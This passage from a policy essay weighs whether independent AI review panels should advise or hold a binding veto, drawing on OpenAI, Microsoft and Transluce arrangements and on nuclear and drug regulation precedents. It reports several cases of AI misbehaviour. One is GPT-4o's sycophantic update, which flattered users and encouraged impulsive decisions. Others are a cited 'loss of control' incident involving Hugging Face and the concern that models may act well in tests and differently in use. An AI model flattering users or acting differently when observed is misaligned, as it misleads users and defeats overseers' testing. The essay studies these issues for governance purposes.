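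Transluce accepted a tighter restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The public will therefore learn only about models OpenAI has already released, although internal models can also cause harm. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to restrict the 1956 letter from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) in much the same way.

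The table compares the current arrangements.

| Reviewer | Who chooses the experts | What they may see | What they publish | Who must act on their findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Information that the AI Office shares or requests from developers | Alerts go to the AI Office | Nobody, but the Commission may investigate |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | The two governments, which employ the testers | What each developer agrees to provide | Some results | Nobody |
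| Auditor under the White House accord | The developer | Not specified | Reports go to a board committee | The board committee, under a voluntary promise |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluator | Anthropic | Access like an employee's, by Anthropic's promise, with details still to settle | Rules still to settle | Nobody |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff | Reports, with confidential material removed | Nobody |

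Every reviewer in the table except the EU panel and the government institutes depends on the company under review for its appointment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes this as a lopsided power dynamic. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry about its next contract. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the larger assessment planned for 2027.

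Researchers also told NPR that testing methods are immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, said it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. A company could therefore have a reasonable scientific objection to an evaluator's warning, but at present it does not have to state that objection publicly.

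### A panel with the final word on a contract

One agreement has given outside experts a deciding role, though not over safety. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI declared it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

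Microsoft and OpenAI needed an outside panel to verify AGI because a lot of money depended on the decision and neither could trust the other to make it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and received a share of its revenue. Under the 2025 agreement, that share would continue until the panel verified AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would also end on verification, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it.

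The panel could reject OpenAI's claim to have built AGI, but it could not declare AGI if OpenAI made no such claim. It also had no say over whether OpenAI could train or sell the system. If the panel had confirmed that OpenAI had built a machine more capable than most workers, the immediate consequences would have been financial.

In April 2026 the companies revised their deal so that the main payments that had depended on the panel's verdict, from OpenAI to Microsoft, run until 2030 whatever OpenAI's technology achieves. The original arrangement still shows that AI companies will accept a binding outside judgement when both sides need one to protect their own interests, but it is not evidence that they would accept one on safety, where most of the people at risk are not parties to the contract.

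OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that approved decisions by either company to deploy its most capable models, starting with GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023). The board reviewed only deployment, not decisions to train a model. Because it belonged to the two companies, it could stop one of them from acting alone but was not an independent check on both.

### The GPT-4o update

In two episodes at OpenAI, the company's advisers had doubts but no power to act on them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

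OpenAI described the decision in a post on 2 May. Its standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' impressions. It released the update and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

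The testers worked for OpenAI, so the decision did not override an independent panel. They had also complained about the model's tone without identifying sycophancy as the danger, which made their warning easier to set aside. Still, their impressions were a better guide than the tests. One reason is that OpenAI had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often reward agreement. A trial that measures whether users like a model is likely to miss sycophancy too.

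OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions before launch, but it kept the final decision for itself.

### The well-being council and adult content

In October 2025 OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a group of eight outside specialists in subjects such as psychology and child development. The company said it would remain responsible for its own decisions. On the same day Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon allow erotic content for age-verified adults.

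The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council's members had unanimously objected when OpenAI told them in January that it intended to go ahead. They worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get past the age checks. By the time of the report, OpenAI had postponed the feature, saying that other work was a higher priority and that it still believed in treating adults like adults but needed more time to get the experience right. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

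OpenAI kept to its plan after its advisers objected, but dropped it before launch. The council's warning may have contributed, though OpenAI's stated reasons concerned priorities and quality. The members' worry about children was a factual claim that others could have tested by measuring how often the age checks mistook a child for an adult. Their worry that adults would become dependent was partly a judgement about how far a company should protect people from their own choices.

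The public learned of the council's objections through a newspaper. OpenAI had no duty to publish the council's advice or reply to it. It published the testers' doubts about GPT-4o only after the update had failed in public. Nobody outside the company can tell how often its advisers have objected to a launch that then went well.

### Who can stop a release

Governments have some ways to stop a model, but none requires a panel's approval. The European Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model from the European market, usually after people have begun using it. The scientific panel can prompt an investigation, and the Commission can appoint panel members to test the model on its behalf.

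Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Officials can therefore block a model before its public release, but they make the decision themselves, without a published vote by outside experts.

American states can sue AI companies. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A judge could restrict what the company does, but lawsuits are slow and usually come after an incident.

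OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the closest thing to a safety veto in the United States. It can require changes to a model or halt its release under safety conditions that OpenAI accepted before the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure in October 2025. The committee will also receive Transluce's full report, so an outside evaluator's findings could lead directly to a decision to stop a model. But the evaluators can only advise the committee, whose members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company.

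## Whether an independent AI review panel should advise or bind

The panels in these cases ranged from secret advisers to ethics boards whose refusals nobody can reverse. In the last column of the table, "ignored" means officials knew the panel's opinion and decided against it.

| Case | Panel's power | Direction of override | Reasons given | What followed | How officials weakened the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
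| Fermi reactor, 1956 | Advice, at first secret | Permissive | Research would answer the safety questions before the reactor ran | Five years of dispute; a 1957 law that made the panel's reports public; a partial melting in 1966 that did the public no harm | Ignored |
| Reactor committee (ACRS), 2025–26 | Public advice | None on record | Faster licensing, less duplication | A narrower role under a new rule and a bill that the House passed | Scope cut |
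| Eteplirsen, 2016 | Public advice | Permissive | A small rise in a muscle protein might help; the disease was fatal | Still on sale in 2026 without a trial confirming its benefit | Ignored |
| Aducanumab, 2021 | Public advice | Permissive | Removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help | Three resignations; little insurance cover; Biogen stopped selling it | Asked another question |
| New drugs in general, 2010–21 | Public advice | Mostly restrictive after one year | Seldom published | The share of new drugs sent to a panel fell from 55 to 6 percent | Not convened |
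| Ozone limit, 2008 | Advice that the EPA must answer | Permissive | Uncertain evidence; the number was a policy choice | A court upheld the health limit in 2013 | Ignored, with reasons |
| Fine-particle limit, 2006 onwards | Advice that the EPA must answer | Permissive | Some studies belonged to a different limit | A court rejected the reasons in 2009; the EPA tightened the limit in 2012 | Ignored, then members replaced |
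| Virginiamycin in animal feed, 1998 | Advice that ministers had to answer, as a court later held | Restrictive | Precaution against resistant bacteria | The court upheld the ban in 2002 | Ignored, with reasons |
| Preventive Services Task Force, 2025–26 | Binds most insurers unless the health secretary intervenes | None formally | Legal doubts about appointments | No meeting for more than a year; eight new members | Not convened, members replaced |
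| Vaccine committee (ACIP), 2025–26 | Binds the children's vaccine programme, otherwise advises | Restrictive, without asking the panel | Conflicts of interest, public trust | A court suspended 13 appointments and the new votes | Not consulted, members replaced |
| Research ethics boards | One-way veto | Impossible | None needed | Delays to harmless studies | None of these |

Officials usually decided against panels that could only advise or, with aducanumab, based their decision on a question the panel had not answered. They were more likely to replace a panel's members when the law gave its opinion more force. The EPA, for example, must respond to its air-quality committee's advice, and it has replaced most or all of the members three times since 2018. This pattern is only suggestive, because there are few cases and many are well known for having gone badly.

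Officials approved the Fermi reactor, eteplirsen and aducanumab while admitting that the evidence was incomplete and saying more would come later. The AEC required that evidence before it would let the reactor run. The drugs went on sale first, and the promised evidence came late or not at all. Such delays are common. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites 85 further studies that companies had agreed to do on drugs approved in 2008, of which they had completed 26 five years later. A developer that released an AI system on a promise of further tests would be in the drug companies' position, with its product in use before the tests were done.

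### Who could block a system at all

A panel's advice has little effect unless an official has the power to act on it. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI therefore focus on giving the government the power to block systems, and they either leave the role of outside experts unspecified or limit it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely. It added that licences for development might also be useful, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally first. *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a detailed approval scheme. It noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told the US Senate that they favoured licensing.

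The main argument for giving a review panel a veto is that it changes how companies behave before they apply. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong reason to obey the rules because they cannot sell anything without approval, whereas large technology firms can budget for fines. Carpenter and Ezell add that firms facing an approval decision run more tests than they otherwise would. But the FDA has this effect even though its panels only advise, so the argument supports giving a regulator a veto without settling whether a panel should have one too.

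American policy in 2026 is moving in several directions. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licensing under that framework. Several proposals would go further:

- The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could go ahead.
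- Anthropic has drafted a bill under which an outside evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the department would then take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide. The risk would have to be of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage.
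- ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from an American advocacy group, would let named senior officials halt a system at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.
- The House's FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one of its two sponsors is rewriting it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would create a similar power and override state AI laws.

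In the proposals that describe a role for outside experts, the experts supply evidence and an official or judge decides. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the NSA bill, said outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes closest to proposing a binding panel. It concerns a hypothetical government project to build AGI and takes no position on whether there should be one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with authority over each larger training run and each new internal use. The project's staff would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

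### The case for a binding verdict

The argument for a binding panel is that some AI harms may be irreversible, governments and developers are under pressure to proceed, and officials can set advice aside. If all three are true, an advisory panel could fail to prevent the mistakes that are hardest to correct.

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would be permanent and probably catastrophic. It could happen during training or internal use, before anyone decided to release the model. A thief could also copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and nobody could recall the copy. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an abandoned drug sits on a shelf with little risk of anyone seizing it. The Fermi reactor was harmless during construction because it contained no fuel, but a model may be able to act before its developer finishes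 testing it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

But many AI harms are reversible. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, and the power to order recalls would be enough for most such problems. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that being able to imagine a horrific outcome does not justify the strictest possible rule. Irreversibility is therefore a better reason for binding review of a few steps, such as a much larger training run, than of every release. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for the rest.

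The cases also support the second premise, pressure to proceed. The AEC was promoting nuclear power while it licensed reactors, and both the manufacturer and patients' families pressed the FDA to approve eteplirsen. AI developers compete, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allows the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious rival is overtaking it. A government project might tolerate inconclusive tests for fear of falling behind another country.

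Officials can also be too restrictive. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the FDA's departures from its panels in the year after a vote were restrictive. The US government has held back AI models too. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls led Anthropic to halt access to two models on 12 June 2026, and that it restored access on 1 July. ARI says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". The libertarian Cato Institute complained that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. A panel that could only block releases could not have checked these decisions, but a public panel could have tested the reasons for them.

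Officials can certainly set advice aside, but both the FDA and the NRC usually follow it.

Advisers to companies have less protection. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes a board at Axon, which makes Tasers. Nine of its 11 members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The paper says boards with binding power would probably be more effective, but many companies would probably refuse to create them. Even if a contract required a company to obey its board, the worst legal consequence of disobeying would be liability for breach of contract. A law could impose stronger penalties.

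### The case for advice

One argument for leaving the decision with officials is that approval involves value judgements. Tests might show how often a model helps someone plan a cyberattack, but not how much of that risk people should accept in return for the model's benefits. In ARI's version of this distinction, outside verifiers could check whether a developer follows its published safety framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework is adequate.

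Lawmakers could instead set the acceptable risk in advance and let the panel decide only whether a system meets it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a rule that designers of American reactors must show they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that figure for a reactor, but nobody has an agreed way to estimate a comparable figure for frontier AI, so the panel would have to use its own view of tolerable risk. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal has this problem because the board is supposed to keep to technical safety as far as possible, but would also set the acceptable risk thresholds, which is mostly a value judgement.

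A second argument for an advisory panel is that someone accountable must decide. The Supreme Court gave weight to this argument in Braidwood, a case about the Preventive Services Task Force. But leaving the decision to officials doesn't guarantee that anyone takes responsibility for it. Several of the Task Force's recommendations stalled while it was not meeting, so the health secretary never had to defend blocking them.

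Experts also err and disagree. In 2026 an FDA committee backed the peptide BPC-157 although agency staff had found only one small trial of its effectiveness. Panels on frontier AI would probably disagree more, because the field has less settled evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and familiarity with them strongly predicted how the experts saw the risk. Knowledge may have changed their views, or people with certain views may have read more about the subject. Either way, a board of catastrophic-risk specialists could reach different verdicts from a board of eminent machine-learning researchers, so whoever writes the membership rules would have some influence over the verdicts.

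These are good reasons to let someone correct a panel, but they apply to regulators as well. After eteplirsen and aducanumab, it is hard to argue that officials are reliably better than their panels at judging weak evidence.

The last argument against binding power is that it draws fights over appointments, as the dispute over ACIP shows. Limiting a panel to advice would not end these fights, since the EPA has repeatedly replaced a committee whose advice it may reject. Better protection for members might help. *How to design an AI ethics board* recommends that a board choose its own future members and that nobody be able to remove members over their decisions. But letting a public panel choose its own members would leave it accountable to nobody.

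Hastings-Woodhouse would model the panel on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. Senate confirmation would reduce the constitutional problem raised in Braidwood, but it would not stop a president from dismissing members. NRC commissioners go through a very similar process, and President Trump still dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

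### A hypothetical: 100 systems, 10 of them unsafe

Suppose developers submit 100 AI systems for approval, and 10 are unsafe. A regulator and a panel each miss 30 percent of the unsafe systems and wrongly block 10 percent of the safe ones. These invented numbers illustrate how a second approval works.

| Who decides | Unsafe systems passed | Safe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | 3 | 9 |
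| Both must approve, independent errors | 0.9 | 17.1 |
| Both must approve, identical errors | 3 | 9 |
| Regulator decides but accepts 80 percent of the panel's objections, independent errors | 1.3 | 15.5 |

If the errors are independent, the panel also misses 30 percent of the three unsafe systems that the regulator passed, so 0.9 unsafe systems pass both reviews on average. The regulator approves 81 of the 90 safe systems, and the panel then blocks an average of 8.1 of those. If the panel and regulator make the same mistakes, the panel's approval adds nothing.

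With independent errors, requiring both approvals stops 2.1 more unsafe systems and blocks 8.1 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if passing an unsafe system does at least four times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Systems that could cause a catastrophe would easily meet that threshold, but the threshold is higher when unsafe systems are rarer. If only one system in 100 were unsafe, the second approval would block about 42 safe systems for each unsafe one it stopped.

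The last row of the table describes advice that a regulator usually takes. In the Milbank study, the FDA was no more lenient than its panel after about four in five unfavourable votes. At that rate, advice provides most of the benefit of a veto, and making the panel's advice binding would stop only 0.4 more unsafe systems. The calculation assumes that the regulator rejects objections at random. If it rejects them mainly when a system is valuable or politically important, and those systems are also the most dangerous, a veto would be much more useful.

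A block may also turn out to be only a delay, as it was for most of the new products in that study that the FDA held back after a favourable vote. A delay hurts an AI developer more if a rival releases a similar system in the meantime, but the public may lose little if it can use the rival's system.

### Designs between advice and a final veto

Several designs would give a panel more influence than plain advice. The table shows whether each would prevent the weaknesses found in the cases.

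| Design | Ignored | Asked another question | Not convened | Scope cut | Members replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory public review | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Duty to explain | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Second hearing before an override | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| One-way veto | Yes | Yes, if it covers the release itself | Yes, if no verdict means no release | No | No, and it adds a motive |
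| Veto that a named official can lift in public | Partly | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | No | Partly |

Mandatory public review would stop officials from skipping the panel, as the FDA often does. The panel should write its own report, as the ACRS does, because an agency that drafts the panel's questions can leave out the most important one. Developers would object to revealing secrets, and some test results could help attackers. The ACRS already protects secrets by holding a closed session after the open one. A law requiring reviews would protect the panel's scope only until Congress changed the law, as the House has voted to do for the ACRS.

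Requiring officials to explain why they reject a panel's advice would make it harder for them to ignore it without good reasons. The Energy Department has such a duty towards the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, and must answer the board's recommendations but need not accept them. For this duty to help an AI panel, the panel would have to separate its scientific findings from its view of acceptable risk, as the EPA's advisers learned to do.

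Timing is a bigger problem, because a court ruling as slow as the one on ozone could come after a model had been stolen and could not be recalled. The explanation would have to come before the release, with a short period for a court to intervene. The law would also have to let people at risk sue, as well as developers.

**A second hearing** would help most when officials have new evidence, as with eteplirsen, or want to change the legal basis for approval, as with aducanumab. It can also help a developer, because FDA panels that voted twice on a drug usually changed from no to yes. Officials should be able to halt a dangerous system first and hold the hearing afterwards. A second hearing would not stop officials from changing the panel's membership, and the wait might give them time to do it.

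A one-way veto would prevent officials from ignoring the panel, but much would depend on what happened when the panel gave no verdict. Research cannot start without an ethics board's approval. Under the NSA bill, however, developers could release a model once the review period ran out, so an official who favoured a release could let the panel miss its deadline.

A national AI panel would control some of the most valuable products in the world, unlike a single ethics board. If officials could not override it, they would have a strong reason to choose its members or narrow the list of systems it reviewed.

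**A veto that a named official can lift in public** would make the official's responsibility clear and give officials less reason to replace panel members. *How to design an AI ethics board* describes a company version, in which the directors could override the ethics board by matching its voting majority. A federal version would probably be easier to defend in court than a final veto, because the Braidwood ruling relied partly on the secretary's power to stop a recommendation from taking effect.

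The approval of eteplirsen shows the limits of this design. Janet Woodcock had favoured approval long before the panel met, and having to sign the decision did not stop her from approving the drug. The power to lift a veto should therefore belong to someone who has not already championed the AI system. The law could also require that person to hold a second hearing and wait a set number of days before the system is released.

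### Where the analogy is weak

Regulators of drugs and reactors have tests that most experts accept. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone give each a probability. Testers commonly use red-teaming, in which they try to provoke harmful behaviour, but they can only try what they have imagined. Regulators' stress tests of banks had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training may also teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use.

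Weak tests make the burden of proof very important. Like the ACRS in 1956, an AI panel might have no evidence that a system is unsafe and too little to give assurance that it is safe. A binding panel would then have to approve the system if the law required evidence of danger to block it, and refuse if the law required evidence of safety to approve it. Hastings-Woodhouse favours requiring evidence of safety and accepts that this would probably make pauses necessary, because nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's. Someone who opposes a pause could support a binding panel with the opposite burden of proof, but that panel might rarely find enough evidence to block anything.

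AI systems also change after approval. The FDA approves a particular molecule, but a developer or customer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or remove its safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell say it is unclear which changes should count as a new product. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a new vote whenever the project gave a model access to additional systems, data or computing power. That could mean frequent votes, but *How to design an AI ethics board* notes that Axon's board had only two official meetings a year. Congress faced a milder version of this problem in 1962, when it let the AEC decide which licence amendments to send to the ACRS. An AI regulator with the same choice could keep the most contentious changes from the panel.

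AI developers hold much of the relevant expertise and evidence, and they decide for themselves much of what they record and share. The FDA, by contrast, receives trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company, and American bank regulators employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. ARI says there is no healthy market of independent verifiers yet, so it wants government staff to examine developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

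These conditions could improve. Testing methods are developing, and Carpenter and Ezell note that new frontier models may be hard to hide because training them takes huge amounts of computing power. For now, though, a panel and a regulator would probably both rely on the developer's tests, and would both be likely to miss any danger those tests missed. This is close to the case of identical errors in the hypothetical, where a second approval makes no difference. A binding panel would therefore need its own access to the system and its own staff to test it.
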